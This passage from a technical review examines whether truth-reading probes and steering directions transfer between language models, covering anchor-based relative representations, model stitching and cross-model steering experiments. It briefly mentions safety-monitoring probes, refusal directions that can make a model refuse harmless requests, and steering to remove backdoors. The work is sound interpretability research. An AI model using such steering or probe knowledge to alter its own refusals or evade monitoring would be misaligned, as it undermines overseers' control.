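A native mean difference plausibly contains noise that a transferred probe could avoid. If true answers in the training set are longer or more cautious than false ones, the difference in averages includes length and caution, which also vary widely among true answers. Covariance adjustment removes some of this noise, which is why it raised the native score from 0.87 to 0.93. Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case, since its native mean difference is almost useless for reading truth even though truth is easy to read from its activations. A transferred probe need not point along such a direction, and may work better if it doesn't.

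Many directions can separate true from false statements about equally well, so a transferred probe can be correct without matching the native mean difference. Ying and colleagues' covariance-weighted cosine would compare these directions better than ordinary cosine does.

A less favourable explanation is that the two probes rely on different cues. Hard mathematics problems may differ from easy ones in vocabulary, notation and subject, so one probe could use notation and the other vocabulary, yet both could have similar AUROCs. The same could happen with TruthfulQA, where wrong answers often repeat popular misconceptions and right ones often contain qualifications. The transferred and native probes would then misclassify different answers, whereas they would mostly misclassify the same ones if both detected one underlying signal. Neither November paper reports how far the two probes' errors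 overlap for truth.

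## Comparing models by distances to shared examples

When a probe fails to transfer through a fitted map, the cause may be a poor map rather than a difference in how the two models represent truth. Another approach describes each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a fixed set of anchor texts. This gives every model the same coordinate system, so no map between models is needed.

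### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced this description. They had noticed that when they trained the same network several times, the coordinates of its activations changed but the angles between them hardly did. To use the method, choose $k$ anchors and run them through the model. The relative representation of a text $x$ is then a list of cosines:

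$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(h(x), h(a_k))\big).$$

The list has $k$ entries regardless of the model's width. If a second model processes the same anchors in the same order, the 17th entry in both models' lists is the similarity to anchor 17.

Here is an example with three anchors. Model B's activations are model A's, turned by 90 degrees, doubled in length and placed in a wider space:

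| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| Anchor 3 | (3, 4) | (−8, 6, 0) |
| New text | (4, 3) | (−6, 8, 0) |
| Relative representation of the new text | (0.8, 0.6, 0.96) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.96) |

The raw activations can't even be compared, but the relative representations are identical.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the activations doesn't change the cosines, but shifting them all does. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of everything in model A turns the new text's representation into (0.98, 0.99, 1.00). The three anchors now look almost equally close, and anchor 2 looks closer than anchor 1, reversing their order. Moschella and colleagues assume that networks keep their activations roughly centred on zero. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) subtracts the average activation to ensure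 this. Stretching some axes more than others also changes the cosines, and centring does not fix that.

The early tests used small models and did not involve truth. Moschella and colleagues compared the vectors for about 20,000 English words in two collections, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's two raw vectors was 0.01, while the average between its two relative representations, computed with 300 anchors, was 0.86. They also trained classifiers to sort questions by type using one language model's relative representations, then tested those classifiers on other models. The classifiers scored 76 out of 100, compared with 88 on the model they were trained on and 21 when they used raw activations.

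### What a probe does in anchor coordinates

A linear probe on a relative representation has one weight $w_i$ per anchor. Writing $\hat h$ for an activation scaled to length 1, its score is

$$\sum_i w_i \cos(h(x), h(a_i)) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, \hat h(a_i)\Big)\cdot \hat h(x).$$

The probe is therefore an ordinary direction, the sum of the anchors' activations weighted by $w_i$. It can be moved to another model by applying the same weights to that model's activations for the same anchors. This works if the weighted sum points in a useful direction in both models.

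Bakker and Louizos changed the method in two ways. They used the angle itself instead of its cosine, which makes little difference, and they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angle:

$$g(x) = \big(h_0(x),\ h_1(x),\ \dots,\ h_{L-1}(x)\big).$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $g(x)$ has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, but with 300 anchors the final representation has only 300. The method can therefore compare models with different numbers of layers without matching their layers to each other.

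The layers do not count equally, however. If a text and an anchor both have activations of length $n_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, with an angle of $\theta_\ell$ between them, then

$$\cos(g(x), g(a)) = \frac{\sum_\ell n_\ell^2 \cos\theta_\ell}{\sum_\ell n_\ell^2}.$$

Bakker and Louizos joined the layers without rescaling them, so layers with longer activations get more weight. If the activations from two layers have lengths 10 and 100, the second gets 99% of the weight. Activations usually grow longer as each layer adds to the residual stream, so the joined version probably reflects the later layers most. Probes that used a single layer, chosen with labels from the source models, did about as well, so the main benefit of joining layers is not having to choose one.

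### Predicting the chosen option and the correct one

Bakker and Louizos ran their main truth-related tests on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B). The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions) and the general-knowledge part of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Each dataset had a two-option and a four-option version. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. The 300 anchors were other questions from the same dataset.

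They trained a probe on each model and applied it unchanged to the others. For each target model, they chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models, so the choice used no labels from the target.

One set of probes predicted which option the model would choose. These transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 or higher on every dataset. Another set predicted which option was correct:

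| Dataset | Models' own accuracy | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 69% | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| MMLU, two options | 87% | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ, two options | 96% | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 55% | 0.841 | 0.769 | 79% |
| MMLU, four options | 79% | 0.948 | 0.943 | 99% |
| SciQ, four options | 91% | 0.986 | 0.980 | 99% |

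Bakker and Louizos report average retention of 90.7% for the correct option, but retention on TruthfulQA differs greatly from retention on the other two datasets. The models' accuracy may explain the difference. When a model answers 96% of questions correctly, its chosen option is nearly always the correct one, so a probe that detects the choice will look like a probe that detects truth. Only TruthfulQA produces enough wrong answers to distinguish the two kinds of probe.

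With two options, a probe that perfectly read the model's choice and nothing else would have an AUROC for the correct option about equal to the model's accuracy, which is 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It would score somewhat higher if it also read how strongly the model leaned towards its choice, since models tend to lean less strongly when they are wrong. The transferred probes scored 0.73, about what such a probe would get. The native probes scored 0.89, so they detected information about the correct option that the model's choice did not contain, and most of that information did not transfer.

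Other results from the same experiments fit this reading. A probe trained on SciQ scored 0.74 on two-option TruthfulQA, both in the same model and in a different one. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.73 in a different model. Changing the model therefore lowered the score about as much as changing the dataset, and changing both lowered it no further. It seems that all these probes pick up a general signal that survives either change, while the part specific to TruthfulQA is lost.

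Shortening the prompt had a similar effect, lowering the scores of native anchored probes by 0.08 on average but those of transferred probes by only 0.01. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that the best native probes rely partly on brittle features that fail when the wording or the model changes.

The researchers also tested whether probes transfer without anchors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe trained on one model's raw activations can be applied directly to the other's. These probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48 across the trivia tasks, compared with 0.94 for anchored probes on the same pair. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so the average is more informative than any single result. As in the CHORD pilot, equal dimensions were not enough for raw probes to transfer.

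### Weak targets and model size

Transfer to Llama-3.2-3B failed on two-option TruthfulQA. Probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.46, although the model's own probe identified the correct option well. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of these questions correctly, the lowest accuracy of the six models. Excluding it raises the average for direct transfer from 0.73 to about 0.78, still well below the native 0.89, so it accounts for only part of the loss.

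Llama-3.2-3B is an especially useful test because its choices give very little information about which option is correct. Its activations contain that information, but the other models' probes can't use it, as we would expect if those probes mainly detect which option a model chose.

The same pattern holds across all 36 combinations of target model and dataset. Other models' probes tended to work better where the target model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.976. Some of this correlation comes from large differences in difficulty between the datasets, but even within two-option TruthfulQA, the six models ranked in exactly the same order on both measures.

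A separate experiment compared three Llama models of very different sizes on questions from all subjects in MMLU, with two options each. These are the AUROCs for predicting the correct option:

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on the 70-billion-parameter model as that model's own probe did (0.948 against 0.960), but the larger model's probe performed at chance on the smaller model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's probe uses features that larger models keep, while the larger models' probes rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

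In the first row, the same probe scored 0.68 on the model it was trained on and 0.95 on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The improvement must have come from the target model, which is odd if a probe's score measures how well it has captured truth. A probe that detects which option a model favours would produce this pattern, because the largest model favours the right option far more often.

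These results are weak evidence for convergence. A correspondence between two models' representations holds in both directions, but the 8B probe retained 98% on the 70B model while the 70B probe retained only 70% on the 8B model. Transfer scores depend on the quality of the target and on what each probe learned, as well as on what the models share. All three models also come from one family. A better test of convergence would use several families, and questions on which the models' choices often differ from the correct answers.

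### Labels hidden in the anchors

These probes could also transfer without a shared truth direction because, in the trivia experiments, the anchors come from the same pool as the probe's training questions and can overlap with them, and the correct option for each question is the same for every model.

Suppose a probe learns a weight of +1 for every anchor whose first option is correct and −1 for every anchor whose second option is correct. In the target model, those weights produce the direction

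$$\sum_{\text{first correct}} \hat h(a_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{second correct}} \hat h(a_i).$$

If there are equally many anchors of each kind, this is the target's own mean-difference probe, trained on the anchors' labels, which would be all the source had supplied. It would work on any model in which a mean-difference probe works, even if that model has nothing in common with the source.

Real probes will not have weights this simple, but their weights could contain some of this information, which would help explain how a poor probe from a small model could do so well on a large one. It can't be the whole explanation, because such a probe should also have had some success on Llama-3.2-3B, where the correct option was readable. Anchors unrelated to the questions would remove the problem, but Bakker and Louizos always took theirs from the task data.

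The other two tasks are less vulnerable to it because their labels depend on what each model wrote. On safety monitoring, where the probe predicts whether a separate classifier will label a model's response unsafe, average retention was 85%. The mathematics task is closer to truth because the probes predict whether a model's final answer will be correct. Four models, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, wrote solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, and the probes read the average activation over the first 128 tokens. Native anchored probes scored 0.818 and transferred ones 0.780, a retention of 88%.

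### A failure on one task only

The mathematics probes failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that was not among the source models, even though correctness was about as readable in it as in the other models. Transferred probes scored 0.52–0.53, while anchored probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.785–0.787.

GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause. The design doesn't prevent transfer in general, because trivia probes for the correct option averaged 0.94 on the same model, including 0.86 on two-option TruthfulQA. Another possible cause is that the model's first 128 tokens contain a different kind of text from the other models' first 128. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning setting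 on medium, so it may still have been reasoning through the problem when the other models were already writing out a solution. Probing it at a comparable stage of the solution would test this.

Two other models from outside the original group, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B, also did well on trivia. Their transferred probes scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two-option TruthfulQA, or about 80% and 86% retention. Both are higher than the 59% average within the original group, which suggests that a target model's ability to answer the questions matters more than its family.

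### How much of the pattern the models share

Anchored probes normally depend on knowing which anchor in one model corresponds to which in the other. Bakker and Louizos tested how much of this correspondence can be recovered from the distances alone. They took 600 safety-related prompts and computed the angle between every pair in each of two models. They then shuffled the order in one model and used a matching algorithm to pair up the prompts from the two tables of angles alone. The algorithm first compared each prompt's overall spread of distances to the others, then adjusted the pairing to make the two tables agree as closely as possible.

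The algorithm matched 20.7% of the prompts correctly, where random pairing would get 0.16%. A safety probe transferred through this partly wrong matching had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 with the correct matching and 0.55 with random matchings. Models from the same family were easier to match. Between families, the algorithm correctly matched 10% of the prompts from one dataset and 5% from the other.

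This is strong evidence that different models arrange the same prompts in similar patterns, because the algorithm had no labels and no access to the text. But the shared pattern, like similarity scores, may reflect topic rather than truth or safety. Agreement between two models' tables of angles only weakly predicted how well a probe would transfer between them (a rank correlation of 0.15), and CKA was not a reliable predictor either.

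### Ten behavioural directions in five models

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) used anchors to compare directions rather than to move probes. Its 300 anchors came from 15 benchmarks on a wide range of subjects, and none of them appeared in the data used to find the directions. The models studied were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B.

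For each of ten properties, including refusal, sentiment, toxicity and sycophancy, they computed each model's mean-difference direction from 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. They took the cosine of that direction with each centred anchor activation, which gave 300 comparable numbers for every model.

Directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but 0.19 between Gemma and these four. The researchers chose one layer per model to maximize this similarity, so 0.79 somewhat overstates how similar the models are. The choice of layer mattered much less for detection, which worked about equally well when they used the same relative depth in every model.

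One of the ten properties is called "factual", and the four models had similarities of 0.71 to 0.93 on it. Its positive prompts are MMLU exam questions and its negative prompts are questions from public opinion surveys. The direction separates exam questions from opinion questions, which also differ in topic, wording and format. Neither kind of question is true or false, so the similarities do not show that the models share a truth direction. Probes for this property had an AUROC of 1.00 on each of the four models, as expected for two such different sources of text.

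Gemma's results are also less clear than its low similarity suggests. On the "factual" property, Gemma's direction had a slightly negative similarity to the others, between −0.11 and −0.14. Yet Kim and Han also trained logistic probes on Gemma's anchor coordinates alone and tested them on Mistral, where they reached an average AUROC of 0.92 over the ten properties. Probes from each of the other three models scored 0.94 to 0.95. Gemma and Mistral must therefore have much more in common than one would infer from the similarity of 0.20 between their directions.

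The mean difference may be causing the problem. It also worked poorly as a truth probe in Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model, where a covariance-adjusted probe worked well. If a few coordinates with very large values dominate Gemma's activations, they would distort both the mean differences and the cosines with the anchors. Repeating the comparison with covariance-adjusted directions would show how much of the gap remains.

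### Anchor coordinates compared with fitted maps

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) distinguishes methods that put every model into common coordinates from methods that translate one model's space directly into another's. The two kinds of method support different conclusions about what the models share.

Anchor coordinates don't require fitting a map between the two models, so there is no flexible map that could learn to predict the source probe's scores. If the anchors are also neutral text, a successful transfer means that the models place the test statements in similar positions relative to unrelated texts. The method also makes it easy to compare many models. Ten models need ten passes over the anchors, whereas fitting a map for every ordered pair would take 90 maps.

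A fitted map can correct for differences that anchor coordinates leave in place, such as a stretched axis. It also predicts actual activations, so researchers can measure its error on held-out text and judge whether a poor map might explain a failed transfer. Anchor coordinates don't allow this check, so when a probe fails in them, the models may represent truth differently, or the angles may describe one model's activations poorly.

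Fitted maps have also worked better than relative representations on text. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods by moving linear classifiers between small language models, using the same kind of anchors for both. On sorting questions by type, the average score was 0.36 with relative representations and 0.79 with a Procrustes map, compared with 0.87 without transfer. On sorting news by topic, the scores were 0.39, 0.66 and 0.73.

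Part of the difference may come from how anchors treat directions that vary little. Kim and Han turned their shared directions back into activations by mixing the target's anchor activations. With a single source model, and with $a_i$ and $b_i$ as the centred, unit-length anchor activations of the source and target, a direction $v$ becomes

$$\sum_i b_i\,(a_i \cdot v) = \Big(\sum_i b_i a_i^\top\Big) v = U S V^\top v.$$

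A Procrustes map starts from the same kind of table but drops $S$, which measures how strongly each pair of directions varies together. Keeping $S$ shrinks every direction along which the anchors vary little. In the earlier example of two identical models with variances of 10 and 0.1, the direction (1, 1) would become (10, 0.1), ignoring the scaling to unit length, so the second axis would almost disappear. Truth could easily be a low-variance direction when the anchors are ordinary text.

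This may be one reason the directions that Kim and Han rebuilt for Mistral had weaker effects than Mistral's own. Increasing the strength of the rebuilt refusal direction from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for the native direction. The rebuilt sentiment direction produced less than half the shift of the native one. A probe trained directly on anchor coordinates can partly make up for the shrinkage by giving some anchors larger weights, but those weights must also work for the target model.

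## Testing whether one model can use another's representation

When a probe works on a second model, truth can be read from that model's activations, but the model may not use the information the probe detects. Two stronger tests insert something from one model into another and measure how the second model's output changes. Model stitching inserts whole activations, and transferred steering adds a single direction.

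### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 for image-recognition networks. Take two trained models, A and B, and freeze their weights. Run an input through A up to layer $\ell$, convert the activation with a small trainable layer $s$, and let B finish the computation from its layer $m$ onward. The stitching penalty is the resulting increase in B's loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>m}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B).$$

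If the penalty is close to zero, B's later layers work about as well with A's activations as with B's own.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) made the method a general way to compare representations in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. When they joined image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights, the error rose by at most 3%. It rose by at most 5% when one network had been trained with labels and the other without them. CKA gave inconsistent results for such networks and was close to 0 for some pairs that differed only in their starting weights.

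Stitching and CKA can disagree because stitching ignores features that B's later layers don't need. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to A's activations would lower CKA, but the connecting layer can drop them. Stitching can also show which network's representation works better, while a similarity score can only show that the two networks differ. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers from a network trained on more data could improve a weaker network. This is useful for studying convergence because, if stronger models learn better versions of the same representations, weaker models should improve when those representations are stitched in.

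### Stitched language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family, mostly near their middle layers. They measured how well the combined model predicted the next token of ordinary web text, where a lower loss is better:

| Early layers → late layers | Loss of the late-layer model alone | Loss when stitched | Penalty |
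|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 9B → 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

A penalty of 0.21 means the probability the stitched model gives the correct next token is lower by a factor of about 1.2 on average, and a penalty of 0.92 means a factor of about 2.5. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and attribute the remaining loss to the smaller model in each pair. That explanation fits GPT-2 small → medium, where the stitched model's loss of 3.08 is almost the same as the small model's 3.07, but not Gemma-2 2B → 9B, where the stitched model did much worse than either model alone.

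They also mapped activations from the smaller model to the larger one's space and back, and the smaller model then lost less than 1%. This is little evidence that the models share representations, because the larger model's layers never process the activations. Any map into a wider space that keeps all the information can be undone, even if it matches nothing in the larger model.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used one model's output head to turn the last-layer activations of a model from a different family into words. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Llama-3-8B scored 58% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70%. In their test of different depths, decoding Qwen's final activations through Llama's head also gave 70%, and decoding Llama's through Qwen's head gave 58%.

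Accuracy therefore followed the model that supplied the activations. That model's last layer already encodes an answer, and the borrowed head only converts it into a letter. The quality of longer generated text also correlated strongly with whether the two models split text into the same tokens (0.90 over 23 pairs). Gorbett and Jana conclude that their models share an output format but not a way of reasoning.

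They support this by repeating the test at earlier layers, where accuracy was 0% up to three-quarters of the way through the network. But their description of the test mentions only the target's output head. If the mapped activations skipped the target's remaining layers, 0% is unsurprising, because even the target's own middle-layer activations often produce output that makes little sense when sent straight to the head. Chen and colleagues did run the remaining layers, and their stitches worked at middle depth, though only within model families.

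None of these experiments measured truth. A stitched model could predict web text well while losing the distinction between true and false statements, since most next tokens don't depend on it. A test of truth would fit the connecting layer on neutral text, then ask the stitched model whether statements are true. The activations would have to come from a layer where A has not yet computed its answer, or the test would have the same problem as decoding at the last layer.

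### When the connecting layer learns the task

The main objection to stitching is that a trained connecting layer may learn its own solution to the task. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the stitch joined layers from very different depths. They suggest that the connecting layer produced activations that differed from those the receiving layers normally get but gave similar results.

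An invented example shows how this could happen with truth. Suppose B's later layers answer TRUE whenever $x_1 + 3x_2 > 0$. Here $x_1$ is B's truth signal, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $x_2$ is B's tendency to agree with the user, which is 0 for plain statements. Let $t$ be A's truth signal, also 1 or −1. A faithful connecting layer would send $t$ to $(t, 0)$. But a layer trained to make B answer correctly gains more by sending $t$ to $(0, t)$, because $x_2$ has three times the weight of $x_1$. The stitched model would then be right every time, but it would use A's truth signal to set B's tendency to agree and would not use B's own truth signal.

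*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train the connecting layer. Task loss matching trains it to improve the stitched model's output. Direct matching trains it to reproduce the activation B would have had on the same input, without using the output.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared direct matching and task loss matching by stitching image classifiers to themselves. For each layer, they checked which layer came out as most similar, which ought to be the layer itself. Direct matching was right every time. Task loss matching was right for 64% of layers in one architecture and 24% in the other, a small vision transformer. Task loss matching had started from the direct-matching solution, so optimizing for the task caused the errors. Balogh and Jelasity attribute them to the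 connecting layers producing activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, as $(0, t)$ would be in the example.

Bansal and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They kept the connecting layer linear and also tried stitching from an untrained network, which gave a high penalty, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes using a random network to measure unwanted learning. This control shows that the connecting layer can't solve the task alone, but it wouldn't detect the problem in the example. Stitching from an untrained A would fail, as it should, because A has no truth signal, but the connecting layer could still send a trained A's signal to the wrong place.

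Direct matching is the better safeguard, but it can be too strict because it counts errors in directions that B's later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, training the connecting layer to reproduce B's activations at the stitch and in later layers. Both language-model studies fitted their maps to activations rather than to the final output, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them. Their penalties are more likely to overstate the differences between models than to hide them.

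### Steering with another model's truth direction

Steering makes it possible to test truth specifically. Sadeghi and Becker took the mean-difference direction for truthfulness from one model, mapped it into another as a displacement, scaled it to a unit vector $w$, and added it to the second model's activations:

$$h \;\to\; h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\, w,$$

where $a$ is the strength. For each TruthfulQA question, they compared the log-likelihood of the true answer with that of the most likely false one. The steering effect $S$ is the increase in this margin.

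A stronger push usually has a larger effect, but it also disturbs everything else the model does. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect $K$ on 200 neutral sentences, as the average divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unsteered}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

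They tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated to find its effect at a fixed budget $K=\kappa_0$. The budget was the side effect of the target's own direction at a modest strength, about 0.001 to 0.002 nats for truthfulness. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two models' mean differences and $M$ is the ridge map from A to B, the share of steering that survives the transfer is

$$\frac{S(M D_A)}{S(D_B)},$$

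with both effects measured in B.

For truthfulness and sentiment together, this share was the 44–93% given earlier. For truthfulness alone, it was 44–69%:

| From → to | Steering effect kept | Probe's above-chance AUROC kept | Probe's $d'$ kept (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 44% | 89% | 75% |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 54% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 53% | 88% | 73% |
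| Gemma → LLaMA | 62% | 91% | 79% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 69% | 89% | 76% |

Probes kept more of their performance than steering did in all six truthfulness pairs. The gap was smaller on the $d'$ scale and almost disappeared for LLaMA → Qwen. Under thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, only LLaMA → Gemma counted as sharing the probe but not the steering direction. The other five were inconclusive.

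The effects were also small. Qwen's own direction raised the margin by 0.60 nats, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the best false one by 1.8. LLaMA's direction, carried into Qwen, multiplied them by about 1.5. Changes of this size often won't alter which answer the model gives. But the effects depend on which direction is used. When Sadeghi and Becker carried Gemma's mean difference into the other two models using the rule meant for probes, with the side effect held equal, truthfulness stayed the same or got slightly worse.

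Gemma's direction is almost useless as a truth probe, yet it steers Gemma about as strongly as Qwen's direction steers Qwen, and it kept more of its effect in the other models than most directions did. The best truth probe in each model had only 21–64% of the steering effect of that model's mean difference. Since probing and steering work best with different directions even within one model, a transferred direction has to be compared with the target model's own direction for the same purpose.

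Sadeghi and Becker found the same tendency when they counted changes in models' answers. They steered models toward saying "I don't know" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Directions from another model produced 30–79% of the increase in such replies that the target model's own directions did, while probes for the same property kept 89–96%.

### How much of the loss comes from the map

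Sadeghi and Becker warn that part of the steering loss may come from their maps, which they fitted on Wikipedia text and which matched the TruthfulQA answers poorly. Steering is also more sensitive to an imperfect map than probing is. To a first approximation, steering changes the answer in proportion to how much of the added vector lies along the target model's own mean difference. A mapped direction with a cosine of 0.6 to that difference would have about 60% of the difference's effect at equal strength. A probe with the same cosine could lose much less if the rest of it lies along directions in which activations hardly vary. In the six truthfulness pairs, the cosines were between 0.53 and 0.81, so a steering loss of roughly the observed size is expected. It is unclear whether the mismatch in direction comes from the models or from the map.

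Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this for refusal. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they computed the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the resulting direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. They then carried each model's direction into the others with ridge maps and measured how much of the target's own effect it reproduced:

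| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal steering recovered |
|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |

The general map recovered just over half of the steering effect, and 32 extra prompts restored the rest. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the effect.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score. Let $X$ hold the source model's centred activations on the texts used to fit the map, let $\lambda$ be the ridge penalty, and let $\delta$ be the direction to carry. The score is

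$$c = \frac{\big\lVert (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\,\delta\big\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

It is close to 1 if the texts vary strongly along $\delta$ and 0 if they don't vary along it at all. They prove that if the two models correspond linearly on these texts and on the prompts that define the direction, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

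$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ depends on the pair of models. For refusal, $c$ was 0.88 with the general map and 0.995 with prompts of the relevant kind added. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, the bound falls from 28 degrees to 6.

Maps fitted on Wikipedia could easily capture truth poorly too, since few Wikipedia sentences are false. Better-chosen texts might therefore remove some or even most of the 31–56% loss in truthfulness steering, but nobody has run that experiment. Armstrong and colleagues did transfer directions that pick out correct answers between models, but used them only for reading, not steering.

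The 102% figure is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. If harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters in each model, any map that fits both clusters must send the difference between A's cluster averages to the difference between B's, which is B's refusal direction, even if the models have nothing else in common. Armstrong and colleagues found that the same 32 prompts, sorted into harmful and harmless, were enough to build a direction in the target model with 97% of the full effect. So the result shows that a linear map can transfer the direction, and that a loss of effect through a general map need not reflect a difference between the models. The 54% recovered through ordinary questions is better evidence that the models themselves correspond.

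### Transferred steering for other concepts

Most other experiments with transferred steering are not about truth. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tried to change the language of a model's replies and succeeded for some languages but not others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from other models in the same family reduced toxic text. Sadeghi and Becker cite Bello and colleagues (2025) for using small models to steer larger ones, but not for any result about truth.

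These results need a comparison with untransferred or random directions, because steering a model along many different directions changes its behaviour. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Agarwal in which translated directions succeeded 71.0% of the time across 20 pairs of models, compared with 68.0% for the target's own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the translated directions was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a study by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behaviour worked across four model families, but random directions changed behaviour about as much.

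The broadest evidence on how models use their activations comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, there or later in the text. The calculation averages the effect of small changes over many contexts:

$$v_{\text{word}} = J^\top u_{\text{word}},$$

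where $J$ describes how a change at that layer alters the final layer, and $u_{\text{word}}$ is the vector the model uses to score the word at the output. These directions depend on what the later layers do with an activation, so comparing them is a comparison of use.

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They did this for 56 pairs of models from different families. A push toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they also measured side effects on about 2,500 other words. At middle depth, the side effects of the rotated directions and those of the target model's own directions had a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.85 for a ridge map, the best linear map, and zero for rotations fitted on mismatched words. The rotation therefore reached 92% of the best linear map's correlation, whereas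 Sadeghi and Becker measured a share of the target's own effect.

These results suggest that language models from different families agree substantially on how activations lead to words. In a related comparison, the similarity of word directions between models of different families rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off, with little sign of further convergence among larger models. But these results are not direct evidence about truth. Even a direction for the word "true" would only make a model more likely to say "true", regardless of how the model represented the statement. A closer test would find the direction in each model that most favours the answer TRUE over FALSE when the model judges a statement, and then check whether a rotation fitted on ordinary words maps one model's direction onto the other's.

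### Do models agree more on reading truth than on using it?

Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest this, since probes kept more of their performance than steering did in all six truthfulness pairs, on both scales. But the six pairs come from only three models and one dataset, and the two percentages measure different things. Neutral-text maps also put steering at a disadvantage, so this gap could appear even between two models that used truth in the same way.

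Armstrong and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that the gap comes from the models. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, reading correct answers on TruthfulQA recovered 77% of the target model's own gain, compared with 54% for steering refusal. When they added unlabelled prompts of the relevant kind, the figures rose to 98% and 102%. This compares reading one concept with steering another, so it can't settle the question for truth.

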